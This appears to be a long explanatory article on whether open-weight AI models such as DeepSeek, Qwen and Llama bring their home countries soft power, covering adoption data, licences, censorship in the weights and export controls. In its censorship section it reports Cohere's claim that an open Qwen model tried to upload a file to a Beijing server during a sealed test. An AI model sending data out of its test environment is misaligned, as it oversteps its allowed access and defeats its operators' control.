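# Open-weight AI models as soft power: DeepSeek, Qwen, Llama and the American response

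## How could giving away an AI model bring a country influence?

An open-weight AI model is one that anyone can download and run, because its developer has published its weights, the numbers it learned in training. The best-known companies that give such models away are Chinese: DeepSeek, a Hangzhou start-up whose R1 model startled investors in January 2025, and Alibaba, the technology group behind the Qwen models. The American company Meta did the same with Llama. Some analysts and officials argue that giving models away wins the company's home country influence abroad, which they usually call soft power.

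Joseph Nye, the Harvard political scientist who coined the term "soft power", wrote in *Soft Power* (1990) that it is at work when "one country gets other countries to want what it wants". He contrasted it with command power, which means ordering others about. In *What China and Russia Don't Get About Soft Power* (2013), he listed coercion, payment and attraction as the ways to get an outcome from someone else. In *The End of the Long American Century* (2025), Robert Keohane and Nye count coercion and payment as hard power and only attraction as soft. Nye gives a good example of attraction in *Soft Power and Higher Education*. Aleksandr Yakovlev, a Soviet exchange student at Columbia University in 1958, took ideas home with him and decades later became a liberalising influence on Mikhail Gorbachev.

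Nye also insisted that power shows in changed behaviour, and that large resources alone don't prove it. Duck of Minerva's *What's the Matter with Soft Power?* quotes his complaint that even colleagues mistook soft power for "cultural and commercial goods". In 1990 he thought Japan's fashionable consumer products brought it less influence than films and television brought the United States, because buyers did not connect the products with wider values. In polls from 2003, respondents in most countries admired American technology, but large majorities disliked America's growing influence on them. So people can like a country's technology and use it daily without wanting what its government wants.

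### What a downloader gets

Users of a closed model, such as the leading ones from OpenAI and Anthropic, send prompts to the owner's service and get responses back. The owner keeps the weights and can change the price or stop serving a country. Someone who downloads open weights has their own copy of the model. In *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford brief on the Chinese models, Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) stress that such a user can run the model outside the developer's app, keep control of their data and modify the model.

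Developers usually modify an open-weight model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on examples chosen for a particular task, language or group of users. The result is called a derivative model. Singapore's national AI programme, for instance, chose Qwen3 as the base for its flagship language model. Fine-tuning costs far less than training a model from scratch, so a good free base is valuable.

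A model's licence determines what others may legally do with it. Alibaba released Qwen3 under Apache 2.0 and DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence. Both licences allow almost any use, including commercial use and redistribution, and Apache 2.0 also grants rights to any patents involved. Moonshot AI, another Chinese start-up, requires products that use its Kimi K2 to credit the model if they have more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue. Terms can change from one release to the next. Alibaba had restricted some versions of the earlier Qwen2.5 to research.

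Most developers keep back their training data and much of their training code, so the recipient can adapt the model but could not rebuild it or produce its successor. The release usually doesn't include hardware to run the model either. The smallest models fit on a smartphone, but the largest, with hundreds of billions of weights or more, need powerful computers that someone has to buy or rent.

### From adoption to influence

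The argument for influence has three steps. First, foreigners adopt the model. Then they come to prefer or rely on its maker's later releases. Finally, the maker's country gets an outcome it wants and would otherwise have missed, such as a vote in an international body or a technical standard that suits its industry.

Advocates of the idea describe this influence in different ways. Ben Brooks and Michelle Fang made an early case for it in *US leadership in AI requires open-source diplomacy*, published in The Hill shortly before Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. They warned that China was using open technology to create "global dependencies" and urged the United States to create its own. Jared Dunnmon linked to their article in a paper that same month arguing for the strategic value of open models. Owen Daniels, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology,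 instead described open models as an overlooked Chinese soft-power strategy in his contribution to Daniels, Repnikova and colleagues (2025), *China's Soft Power Tools and Whether They Work*. He wrote that the models are powerful and easy to customise, and that they give China a way into the AI systems that developing countries are now building. Daniels and Dohmen (2026), in *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition*, note that the American and Chinese governments' AI action plans both call for open models. They want Washington to support open development more strongly, recalibrate its export controls and give firms reasons to adopt permissive licences.

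Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google Brain and was later chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, argued to an audience of Hollywood film-makers that an AI model spreads its makers' values much as films do. He also argued that software companies everywhere are coming to depend on Chinese components. Gardels reported his remarks in *China's Open AI Models Are Advancing Its Global Soft Power*, a 2026 article for Noema.

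Between them these writers propose four mechanisms, and only some of them are attraction.

The most obvious way is through **goodwill among developers**, who may think better of whoever gives them something useful for free. The Stanford brief reports that researchers at Chinese laboratories see open release as a way to earn credibility in the global AI community. But it is unclear whether the company or the country gets the credit. DeepSeek seems to have built its models with little or no direct state support, and Nye observed in *Whatever Happened to Soft Power* (2022) that firms develop soft power of their own, which sometimes helps their government's foreign policy and sometimes conflicts with it. Beijing does try to claim the credit. Its Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 promotes open-source AI and shared development, in implicit contrast to American export controls. But past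 gifts have not always brought China the goodwill it wanted. Nye notes that after it supplied vaccines during the COVID-19 pandemic, polls still put it behind the United States in attractiveness on every continent except Africa, where the two tied.

A country can also gain influence when its models become the **default base for fine-tuning**. Once many developers have built on one family of models, they have code written for it and engineers who know its quirks, and their improvements often flow back to the original developer. Newcomers then have a reason to pick the same base. This is Ng's supply-chain argument, and he adds that America would lose some of its ability to steer the technology. Most of this influence comes from dependence, but some resembles what Nye called agenda setting, because a company whose formats everybody uses strongly influences what counts as normal. Nye placed agenda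 setting between economic inducement and pure attraction.

The third mechanism is **values carried in the model's answers**. Ng's example is a user who asks what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989 and gets an answer that reflects the values of the country the model came from. Brooks and Fang make the same point about the legal requirement that Chinese models follow Communist Party doctrine. If users found such answers persuasive and came to share the outlook behind them, that would be soft power in the full sense. An answer that merely leaves something out is harder to classify. It may keep a question off the agenda, but it does not make anyone admire China, and it stops working once people notice. Nye (2018) thought that when China uses soft-power programmes to manipulate people, the best defence is to expose it openly. Anyone can test an open-weight model for omissions, and a developer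 who dislikes the answers can try to train them out. The mechanism therefore depends on adopters keeping the defaults. The computer scientist Kai-Fu Lee told Gardels that he instead expects each cultural region to align models to its own sensitivities.

The last way is through **sales of the cloud services and chips used with the model**. The law professor Chinmayi Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, describes Qwen as a way to draw customers into Alibaba's cloud business, whose AI revenue helps to justify about $17 billion a year of new infrastructure. Moonshot's licence for its newer Kimi K3 requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement, and the company's revenue from paid access has reportedly tripled since the release. On the hardware side, DeepSeek released a model in August 2025 in a data format that it said was meant for the coming generation of Chinese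 chips. When its next major model appeared in spring 2026, eight Chinese chipmakers had it running on the first day. Any leverage from these sales is commercial, so it counts as hard power under Keohane and Nye's classification.

Much of the talk about the soft power of open models is really about dependence. Dependence can also bring influence. Nye and Keohane argued in 1977 that in an unequal relationship, the side that needs the other less has the advantage. But the two claims need different evidence. Proving attraction requires showing that foreigners have come to want what Beijing or Washington wants, while the case for dependence rests on how much they would lose by giving up the models.

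### The Huawei comparison

Sharma makes the dependence argument in the most detail, using telecom equipment as the example. For two decades Chinese state banks lent to customers of Huawei, China's largest maker of network gear, on terms that no profit-seeking rival could match. Poorer countries had good reasons to accept these loans. In 2006 ZTE, another Chinese supplier, brought Ethiopia $1.5 billion of state credit for a national network. Western lenders would have asked Ethiopia to liberalise its economy in return, but ZTE did not. Mobile subscriptions grew more than tenfold in five years. But by then Ethiopia had lost so much bargaining power that it split the follow-on contract between ZTE and Huawei to regain some.

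Replacing a foreign supplier is expensive even for rich countries. The US Congress first set aside $1.9 billion to remove Chinese equipment from rural networks, but approved costs rose to $4.98 billion, and the work is still unfinished after six years. Washington's main fear had been espionage, but Sharma notes that no one has publicly confirmed that a state spied through a Huawei backdoor. She thinks the power came from being a supplier that customers could not do without.

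She thinks the comparison fails for the weights themselves. A country can copy a weight file, run it on its own machines and keep it indefinitely. No government can embargo the file as it could equipment, or remove it as it could a radio. South-East Asian developers have used this freedom to build their regional models on a mix of American and Chinese base models.

She argues that the comparison holds for everything a country needs besides the weights. The same Chinese companies and financiers are active here, in the same places. Huawei launched a cloud region in Egypt along with an Arabic language model, and it has promised training courses for 300,000 Pakistanis and 150,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa. The "sovereign" AI system that Malaysia announced in 2025 consisted of DeepSeek running on Huawei chips.

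This account of how dependence could form is persuasive, but it is weaker on what China gets from that dependence. Sharma lists Huawei's gains as a lead in declared 5G patents, the standing to propose a new internet architecture at the International Telecommunication Union, and networks too embedded to remove. By Nye's test these are resources, and none is an example of a government changing course because Huawei had built its network. In the Malaysian case the government did change course, but towards Washington, when it withdrew the announcement within a day under American pressure.

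### A file that nobody can take back

The main objection to the whole argument is that a country can't cut off users who have already downloaded a model's weights, so it lacks the hold over them that a supplier gets from being able to withdraw its product. Ng himself says this is why governments want open weights, especially since the White House briefly blocked foreigners from using an Anthropic model in June 2026. CEPA's *Why China's Open Source Message Wins* likewise attributes the appeal of Chinese models to the autonomy they offer, but that autonomy makes users less dependent on Beijing as well as Washington.

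Sharma replies that adopters depend on future releases. Models become outdated quickly, and a country that cannot train its own must get the next one from someone else. Beijing could cut off the supply of new Chinese models, and is reportedly considering export controls on its laboratories' most advanced weights.

The reply has force, though less than the Huawei story suggests. Nye discussed a similar relationship in 1990, between countries that buy weapons and those that sell them. The seller has leverage through spare parts and replacements, and buyers try to escape it by finding several sellers or building an arms industry at home. But while a fighter aircraft eventually stops flying without spare parts, a model without a successor keeps running as before. It falls behind newer models, which hurts its users only if nobody else offers something as good. The Stanford brief counted more than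 a dozen Chinese organisations releasing powerful open models in late 2025, and Mistral in France and OpenAI also release open models. It would therefore matter little if one company stopped. A Chinese export ban covering all the country's laboratories would matter much more, but it would also destroy the reputation for reliability that made the models attractive. Sharma grants that the dependence is shallow for now, since a ministry that can retrain on an American model next quarter is still free to switch.

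### What would count as evidence

Adoption is the easiest link to document, although no one can measure all of it, because people run open models on their own machines. Researchers count downloads and derivative models on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. Neither count shows whether anyone put a model to serious use, so a named ministry or company that runs its services on a model is better evidence than a high download count.

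Testing the second link requires following the same adopters over time. If developers who built on one Qwen model move to the next even when an equally good rival is available, that suggests preference or lock-in, and knowing how hard it is to switch would help to tell which. Sharma proposes watching whether fine-tuned models, tools and trained engineers accumulate around Chinese models faster than users could migrate, and whether South-East Asian developers stop using a mix of base models. Moving a Chinese model to American chips now takes days, but if it took years, her case would be much stronger. Goodwill requires other evidence, chiefly surveys of developers' views of China as well as of DeepSeek.

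Evidence for the third link would be a foreign government that voted, bought or regulated as the maker's country wished, with some reason to think the model contributed to the decision. The model's effect will be hard to isolate, because countries that adopt Chinese models often take Chinese loans and telecom networks too. It would help to compare them with similar countries that borrowed as much but adopted less, or to find officials on record giving the model, or the fear of losing the next one, as their reason. Even real attraction may not serve the state that funded it. The extracts from Nye's 2004 book in *Joseph Nye and Soft Power* (2026) include the example of Saudi Arabia, whose rulers helped spread Wahhabism abroad, but its appeal then helped Osama bin Laden, who wanted to overthrow them.

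## What did DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen gain for China?

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, the day Donald Trump returned to the White House. R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length in writing before it answers. OpenAI had introduced this type of model with o1 but kept the weights private. DeepSeek (2025) announced that R1 performed on a par with o1, published the weights under the MIT licence and explicitly allowed others to train models on R1's outputs. It also released six much smaller models, made by training existing Qwen and Llama models on R1's answers, a method called distillation. Hobbyists could run the smallest at home. These models carry R1's name, but IBM warns in its explainer *DeepSeek* that they are fundamentally different from R1.

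The stock market reacted to R1 a week after its release. On 27 January, shares in Nvidia, whose chips most AI companies use to train their models, fell about 17%. The company lost roughly $590 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss any American company had suffered. The day before, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", referring to the Soviet satellite that alarmed Americans in 1957.

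Investors feared that AI companies would need far fewer chips if a Chinese start-up could match o1 for about $5 million. That figure comes from DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the general-purpose model from which it later made R1, and covers only V3's final training. DeepSeek multiplied the 2.8 million hours of chip time used in that training by an assumed rent of $2 an hour, which gives $5.6 million. It said in the report that this left out earlier research and failed experiments. The sum also leaves out salaries, the purchase of the chips and the extra training that turned V3 into R1. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, estimated that DeepSeek had spent more than $500 million on chips. V3 was still cheap to train by the standards of the time.

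By that summer Nvidia was worth more than ever, but DeepSeek's reputation outlasted the panic. A year after R1, DeepSeek had more followers on Hugging Face than any other organisation, and Qwen came fourth, according to Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem*. Following an account involves no commitment, but follower counts are one of the few available measures of attraction rather than use, and they suggest that developers came to admire DeepSeek. R1 also changed other companies' plans. Baidu, which had long defended closed models, published the weights of its Ernie 4.5 family in June 2025.

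### Why developers build on Qwen

DeepSeek drew more press coverage, but developers mostly build on Qwen. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) has the most careful count of downloads. It tracks about 1,500 language models and assigns each to a country by its developer's headquarters. Nathan Lambert is an AI researcher who campaigns for more American open models. In March 2025, American models had 177 million cumulative downloads and Chinese models had 97 million. The Chinese total passed the American one in late July, and by March 2026 Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads and American models had 723 million.

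Qwen alone accounts for 942 million of those downloads, about four-fifths of the Chinese total. It accounts for almost all of China's lead in supplying base models for others to build on. In January 2024, only 1% of new derivative models on Hugging Face used a Qwen base. By February 2026, 69% did, and the share for all Chinese developers together, including Qwen, was 70%.

One reason is Qwen's range of sizes. R1 has 671 billion weights, far too many for a university group or a small company to fine-tune. Alibaba's Qwen models start at under a billion weights, so a team can experiment cheaply on a small one and then move to a larger one. Lambert and Brand found that Qwen accounts for 44% of downloads of models with fewer than ten billion weights, while DeepSeek accounts for 47% of downloads of models with more than 250 billion.

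Simple licences help too. Wallstreetcn's *In the Past Seven Months, US Open Models "Copied Homework" from China* (2026) describes an August 2026 Hugging Face report on models above 20 billion weights. Of the 178 Chinese models that size released that year, 81% used Apache 2.0 or MIT, compared with 29% of the American ones. Another 41% of the American models had custom terms, which a careful company would want its lawyers to read, and the rest had no clearly stated licence.

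Qwen was also good at mathematics and code for its size. Qwen2.5, which Lambert and Brand regard as the turning point, appeared in September 2024 with specialised versions for both. These subjects are convenient for research on training models to reason, because a computer can check the answer to a maths problem or run a program to see if it works. After R1, many researchers wanted to do this kind of research, and Qwen was the obvious model to use. DeepSeek itself used Qwen for four of its six distilled models.

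By 2026, developers seemed to choose Qwen out of habit. They uploaded 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives a day throughout the first seven months of the year, according to the August report as quoted by Constellation Research, so the growth did not depend on a few big launches.

### Downloads are not users

Hugging Face records a download whenever anyone requests a model's files from its servers. Software companies often run automated tests that may fetch the same model each time, so one engineer can generate thousands of downloads without using the model for anything. Download counts also understate some use. A bank that fetches a model once and serves a million customers from its own machines counts as a single download, and cloud companies that keep their own copies barely show up.

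Small models inflate the download totals most. They are cheap to run and programmers like to use them in automated tests, so a model with 1.5 billion weights routinely gets 10 to 50 times as many downloads as one with 400 billion. In February 2026, six small Qwen3 models together had 32.9 million downloads, about as many as all the models from OpenAI, Mistral, Nvidia, Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

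Lambert and Brand argue that the trend is still sound because other measures of use agree with it. Their best evidence is from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers pay to use models that other companies host. Chinese models' share of the text that leading open models processed there rose from 2.8% to more than 70% in 14 months. This is a good check because it measures paid use, but it supports China's lead better than it supports Qwen's. In January 2026, the leaders on OpenRouter were DeepSeek, with 31%, and the phone maker Xiaomi, with 27%.

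Small models make up an even larger share of downloads in Hugging Face's August report, which covers every kind of model on the site. Among models of known size, those with under one billion weights account for 83% of all-time downloads, and those with over 100 billion account for 1%. No model released in 2026 was among the year's 25 most downloaded, and 13 of the 25 dated from 2022. One of the most popular, a small model that search software uses to compare pieces of text, was downloaded 1.55 billion times in seven months.

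The same report shows that Qwen's totals depend on who is counting. Alibaba told Fortune (2026) that Qwen had passed 3 billion downloads in six months and had more than 300,000 derivatives, while Hugging Face counted 2.045 billion downloads and 151,448 derivatives. Alibaba's totals may include other sites, such as its own ModelScope, but Zhang's article for the state-owned Global Times, *Alibaba's open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot* (2026), attributed the 3 billion to Hugging Face. Even on Hugging Face's lower count, Qwen is well ahead of Google's models, which had 418 million downloads in 2026, and Meta's, which had 227 million. Phoenix's *Hugging Face Report* (2026) put the number of Qwen derivatives at more than 170,000 by the end of November, which is roughly what the summer's pace would have produced.

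The August report found that most of the open models above 100 billion weights that Americans published in the first seven months of 2026 derived from Chinese ones. This sounds worse for the United States than it is, because many of these were only conversions, in which a chip company such as AMD repackages a Chinese model to run well on its own hardware. AMD is using a popular model to sell chips, and could do the same with another model next year.

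### Have developers stayed with Chinese models?

No published study has followed the same developers from model to model over several years, but past download charts offer some clues.

The most common base for fine-tuning has changed twice since 2023. Mistral supplied the base for 57% of new derivatives in December 2023, and Meta's Llama peaked at 44% in August 2024. Both companies had the engineers, tools and tutorials that are now supposed to protect Qwen, and both lost the lead within a year or so. Lambert argues in Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* that Qwen's advantage is bigger and will take a year or more to unwind. Some demand does persist, since Llama and Google's Gemma each kept about 10% of new derivatives through a year in which Meta and Google released few models.

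Users of hosted models switch models much faster. DeepSeek had up to 76% of OpenRouter's open-model traffic in June 2025 and 31% seven months later. Xiaomi released a new model in December and had more than a quarter of the traffic by January. These customers moved from one Chinese company to another, but they could have switched to an American one just as easily.

OpenAI's return to open models is a more direct test. Lambert and Brand compare models by dividing each one's downloads by those of the tenth most downloaded model of similar size at the same age. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, scored about 20 after six months, one of the highest scores they recorded, while DeepSeek V3.2 stayed below 1. This is weak evidence about the small models where Qwen is strongest, but it suggests that developers choose whichever free model is best for the job and feel little loyalty to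 Chinese ones.

Price is a large part of the appeal, so customers can leave if they find a cheaper model. According to Hugging Face's November report, the best open models trailed closed ones by two to five months on some tests and cost about a tenth as much in some uses. Nolan (2026) found American companies becoming more open to Chinese models for similar reasons.

### Governments that chose Chinese models

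AI Singapore, the country's national AI programme, is the best-known public adopter. It makes SEA-LION, a family of models for South-East Asian languages, and built earlier versions on Llama and Gemma. In November 2025 it released a version built on Qwen3, which Alibaba had trained on 119 languages and dialects. It kept offering a Gemma-based model of the same generation, released three months earlier, though news reports presented the Qwen release as Singapore dropping Meta for Alibaba. Thailand's Typhoon models, from the technology arm of the bank SCB, also use both Llama and Qwen. These developers have added a Chinese supplier while keeping American ones, as one would to avoid depending on either country.

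Abu Dhabi went further when its state-funded AI university built K2 Think, a reasoning model, on Qwen2.5 in September 2025 and ran it on chips from the American company Cerebras. By January 2026 the university had moved the series to a base model it had trained itself. Meanwhile the United Arab Emirates had agreed with Washington to build a huge data-centre campus for American chips. Using Qwen evidently did not bring the country closer to Beijing, and within a few months the university had ended whatever dependence it had on the Chinese model.

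Malaysia's short-lived plan to run DeepSeek on Huawei chips reveals more about the chips than about the model. On 19 May 2025 Teo Nie Ching, the deputy communications minister, announced that Malaysia would install 3,000 Huawei Ascend AI processors. Six days earlier the US Commerce Department had warned that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world could break American export rules. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, publicly cited the announcement as proof that China was now exporting a complete AI system. The next day Teo's office withdrew her remarks.

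The American warning concerned only the processors, so Malaysians could keep running DeepSeek's weights on Nvidia hardware. Washington had leverage because Malaysia had reason to fear losing those American chips.

### Censorship in the weights

Some of the censorship that Chinese law requires is in the model's weights, so it remains when someone abroad runs the model on their own machine.

In September 2025 CAISI, the AI centre of the American government's standards institute, published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models. The models repeated inaccurate or misleading Party narratives four times as often as the American models used for comparison. CAISI belongs to a government that competes with China, but academics have found something similar. The political scientists Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models. DeepSeek and Baidu's Ernie Bot refused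 to answer about a third of them, while OpenAI's and Meta's models refused fewer than 3%.

The misleading answers CAISI counted could spread an outlook more easily than refusals could. But both studies measured only what the models wrote, not whether readers came to think better of China.

Adopters can remove much of the censorship. In February 2025 Perplexity, an American AI search company, released R1 1776, a version of R1 fine-tuned to answer freely. Perplexity's experts listed about 300 topics that Beijing censors, and the company trained the model on 40,000 prompts about them. Perplexity reported that, on a test of more than 1,000 examples, the new model answered sensitive questions about as readily as Western models, with no loss of reasoning ability.

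The repair was fragile. Can Rager and colleagues later examined a smaller version of R1 1776 with an automated method for finding topics a model avoids. The fine-tuning still worked well at normal precision, but when they stored the weights at lower precision, as many people do to save memory, the model again refused some questions and gave answers in line with the Party's positions. The fine-tuning seems to have hidden the old behaviour without fully erasing it.

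Most developers will never try to remove the censorship. Someone who adapts Qwen to summarise contracts has no reason to ask it about Tiananmen Square, and neither do most of the product's users. The censorship probably survives in a large share of the 170,000 derivatives, but mostly in products where nobody asks about politics. It would matter far more in a school tutor or a news assistant.

A different kind of suspicion can also reduce goodwill. In October 2026 Cohere, a Canadian company that sells competing models, said that an open Qwen model had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a test in a sealed environment. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) lists this claim among the complaints that preceded Alibaba's next big release.

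### Holding back the best models

That release was Qwen4-Max, on 16 November 2026. Alibaba kept its weights private and sells access through its cloud service and apps. This was closer to a return to normal than to the break with earlier flagships that Stan describes. Qwen3.8-Max, released in August, was the first Max model whose weights Alibaba had ever published, according to a PyTorchKR post on Qwen4-Max (2026), from the Korean forum for users of the PyTorch software. Alibaba still promises to open the smaller Qwen4 models.

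This makes commercial sense for Alibaba, which uses free models to draw customers to its cloud. It also does little to reduce Qwen's use as a base for fine-tuning, since hardly anyone can afford to fine-tune a model with 2.4 trillion weights. But hosting companies and governments that hoped to run a top Chinese model on their own computers now have to use another laboratory's model or become Alibaba's customers.

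Beijing has also begun to seek more control over AI exports. In July 2026 Reuters reported that officials had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the most advanced models. On 16 October the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, with comments due by 15 November, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

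The draft is much milder than the July reports suggested. China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) said that anything already released openly would be exempt. A company that wanted to publish weights containing a restricted technology would need a licence but would get it automatically on filing. Access through an app or a cloud service would not count as an export, but installing a restricted model on a foreign customer's own machines would. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reported that the draft would ban some items outright, including the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data.

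So the proposal would leave open release alone for now, but give officials a filing system that they could later use to refuse it. Catherine Thorbecke reads it similarly in The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), arguing that Beijing is showing it can shut off the supply without doing so. The ministry also promised easier exports for members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body that China proposed in 2025, when they share technology or build AI skills together. This is the plainest sign yet that Beijing wants to trade access to AI for diplomatic support. In Nye's terms, the offer is an inducement, which works only if China can withhold the technology.

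## Was Meta's Llama an American national asset?

Llama is a family of open-weight models from Meta, the American owner of Facebook. In the summer of 2024, developers built more on Llama than on any other open-weight model. Meta gave the first version only to approved researchers in February 2023, but someone posted the weights publicly about a week later. From Llama 2 onwards, Meta also let businesses use the models.

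Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, gave his reasons for releasing Llama openly in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, a July 2024 essay. Most of it is about developers and Meta's own business, but he also answered people who wanted American companies to keep their weights away from China. He thought withholding them would fail because China is good at espionage and a model fits on a thumb drive. American start-ups and universities would lose access to the best models, while Beijing would still have it. He preferred that companies publish their models and work closely with Washington and its allies, so that those governments could use each advance first.

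That was mainly a defence of openness against a security objection. Four months later, in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*, Clegg (2024) made a bolder claim, that the world would settle on one open standard for AI models, as it had with Linux and Android, and that American models should supply it. Nick Clegg, a former British deputy prime minister, was then Meta's president of global affairs. He predicted that the standard would become embedded in infrastructure, manufacturing and finance, and he thought this would happen with or without the United States. He also announced that Meta was offering Llama to American defence and national security agencies and to contractors such as Lockheed Martin and Palantir. Oracle was already using Llama to summarise aircraft maintenance documents, and Scale AI was fine-tuning it to help plan operations.

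Zuckerberg repeated the claim to investors on 29 January 2025, two days after R1 sent Nvidia's shares down. He said DeepSeek had made clear that there would be a global open standard. SiliconANGLE (2025) quoted him as saying, "For our own national advantage, it's important that it's an American standard."

Clegg and Zuckerberg described two benefits to the United States: better software for the Pentagon and setting the standard. The software has nothing to do with soft power, but setting the standard is closer to what Nye called agenda setting. Clegg wrote that setting the standard would support America's "strategic and geopolitical interests", but he gave no example of anything another country would do differently because its developers used Llama.

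### Meta's own reasons

Zuckerberg was candid about the commercial motive. Meta reaches most of its users through phones whose software Apple and Google control, and he resented Apple's fees and its power to block features. He did not want Meta to depend on a competitor for AI as well. Entrepreneur's *Mark Zuckerberg Says Apple's 'Constrained' Platform Is the 'Major Reason'* reports his view that Meta's models would become the industry standard only if they stayed open "generation after generation".

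If Llama became a standard, Meta would also save money. Zuckerberg told investors that as more companies used Llama, chipmakers and software platforms would optimise their products for it and it would become cheaper to run, according to Constellation Research's *Meta on DeepSeek, custom silicon, AI optimizing engineering and business*. Giving the models away cost Meta little revenue. In the July essay, Zuckerberg pointed out that Meta, unlike OpenAI, was not in the business of selling access to AI models.

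Llama could be a national asset even if Meta released it to serve its own interests. But those interests matched America's only while Meta earned its money from advertising and needed a model it could control.

### What China took from Llama

Rivals can download Llama as easily as friends can, which is the obvious objection to calling it an American asset. In November 2023 01.AI, the Beijing start-up founded by Kai-Fu Lee, released Yi, which ranked among the best open models of the time. Developers soon noticed that it used Llama's architecture, the arrangement of calculations that a model's weights fit into. 01.AI had trained its own weights but renamed a few components, and it agreed to restore the usual names so that software written for Llama would work with Yi. DeepSeek's first general language model, released later the same month, also largely followed Llama's design.

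The military case caused more alarm. On 1 November 2024, three days before Clegg's announcement, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers had adapted a 13-billion-parameter Llama model for military use. Some of them worked at institutes under the Academy of Military Science, the People's Liberation Army's main research body. They designed the adapted model, ChatBIT, to gather intelligence and answer questions for commanders. Meta replied that its rules forbade any use by the Chinese military, and that one outdated American model was irrelevant when China was investing more than a trillion dollars in AI.

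Meta was probably right that this model mattered little. The researchers had fine-tuned it on only about 100,000 military dialogues, and Reuters found no sign that the army had put it into service. But the first half of its reply was weak. Meta's rules also barred military use by everyone else, until it made an exception for the United States and its closest allies, and Meta could not enforce them against someone who already had the weights.

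The Yi case gives weaker support to the argument for closing Llama. Meta had described the architecture in a published paper, so 01.AI could have copied it even if the weights had stayed private. Ideas have since moved from China to the United States too. Zuckerberg said on the January 2025 call that Meta hoped to use some of DeepSeek's advances in its own systems.

### A licence with conditions

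Meta calls Llama "open source", but the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of the term, disagrees. Fortune (2024) noted that Llama also failed the Linux Foundation's newer definition. Both bodies want developers to share information about the training data and let anyone reuse the model.

Under Meta's licence, a company that had more than 700 million monthly users when a Llama model came out must ask Meta for permission to use it, which Meta may refuse. This affects only a few giant rivals, but ordinary developers must also display the words "Built with Llama" and begin the name of any derivative model with "Llama". Until version 3.1 they could not use Llama's output to improve a competing model, whereas DeepSeek explicitly invited people to train on R1's output. Meta can also end the licence of anyone who breaks its acceptable-use rules.

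These terms looked generous in 2024, and Lambert and Brand list a "permissive license" among the reasons for Llama 3's success. The terms looked much less generous once R1 was available under the MIT license and Qwen3 under Apache 2.0.

The naming rule made Llama's origin visible, which may have helped American soft power, but it advertised Meta, and few users would have thought of the United States.

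Meta's terms diverged more clearly from American diplomacy in Europe. Meta decided to withhold models that handle images as well as text from the EU, blaming its unpredictable regulation. All the Llama 4 models handle both, so their licence gives no rights to companies based in the EU. In September 2025 Meta extended its national security offer to France, Germany, Italy, NATO and the EU's own institutions. A French start-up still had no licence to build on Llama 4, though it could use Qwen3 freely.

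### The decline after Llama 4

Llama's position was already weakening when Llama 4 appeared in April 2025. Its share of new derivative models peaked at 44% in August 2024, a month before Alibaba released Qwen2.5, and had fallen to 11% by February 2026. On OpenRouter, Meta had 37.4% of open-model use in January 2025, but a year later no Llama model was among the ten most used open models. Lambert and Brand had data only for each month's top ten, so they could not measure Llama's remaining use there.

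Llama 4 might have stopped the decline, but it disappointed developers. Meta had entered a version tuned for conversation in a popular chatbot ranking, where it came second, but the version that people could download came 32nd. Critics also alleged that Meta had trained the models on benchmark answers, which Meta denied. Their size was also a problem, because Llama's following came largely from models that a hobbyist or university group could run, such as the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1, and the smallest Llama 4 had 109 billion weights. Qwen passed Llama in total downloads in September 2025, a year that Zuckerberg had said in January might be the one when Llama and open source became the most advanced and widely used AI models.

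People still downloaded the old models. Llama's cumulative downloads rose from 324 million in September 2025 to 476 million in March 2026, so almost a third of the total came in six months when Meta released no successor. Part of that rise may come from how downloads were counted. Lambert and Brand removed suspicious spikes from the data up to July 2025 but not from later months, and automated tests also inflate the totals. The 11% of new derivatives built on Llama is better evidence that some developers still chose it.

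Llama also shaped the tools developers use. Georgi Gerganov, a Bulgarian programmer, wrote llama.cpp in 2023 to run Meta's model on an ordinary laptop, and people now use it to run Qwen, DeepSeek and many other models. In that sense Llama did become a standard, much as Clegg predicted. But this did not keep developers with Meta, and if anything it helped them leave, since a Chinese model with a similar architecture would work in the software they already had.

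### Closed, then partly open again

In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and put Scale's co-founder Alexandr Wang in charge of a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. On 30 July Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'*, took this as a hint that Meta might scale back its open releases. A week before Zuckerberg's statement, the American government had called for more open models in its AI Action Plan.

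The new division's first model, Muse Spark, appeared in April 2026 with closed weights. Zuckerberg promised that open Muse models would follow, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). Muse Spark came fourth on a widely used index of model ability, well ahead of Meta's earlier models. But developers who had built on Llama could not download it. *Life After Llama*, an article from Andrew Ng's company DeepLearning.AI, called the change "a significant loss for the developer community".

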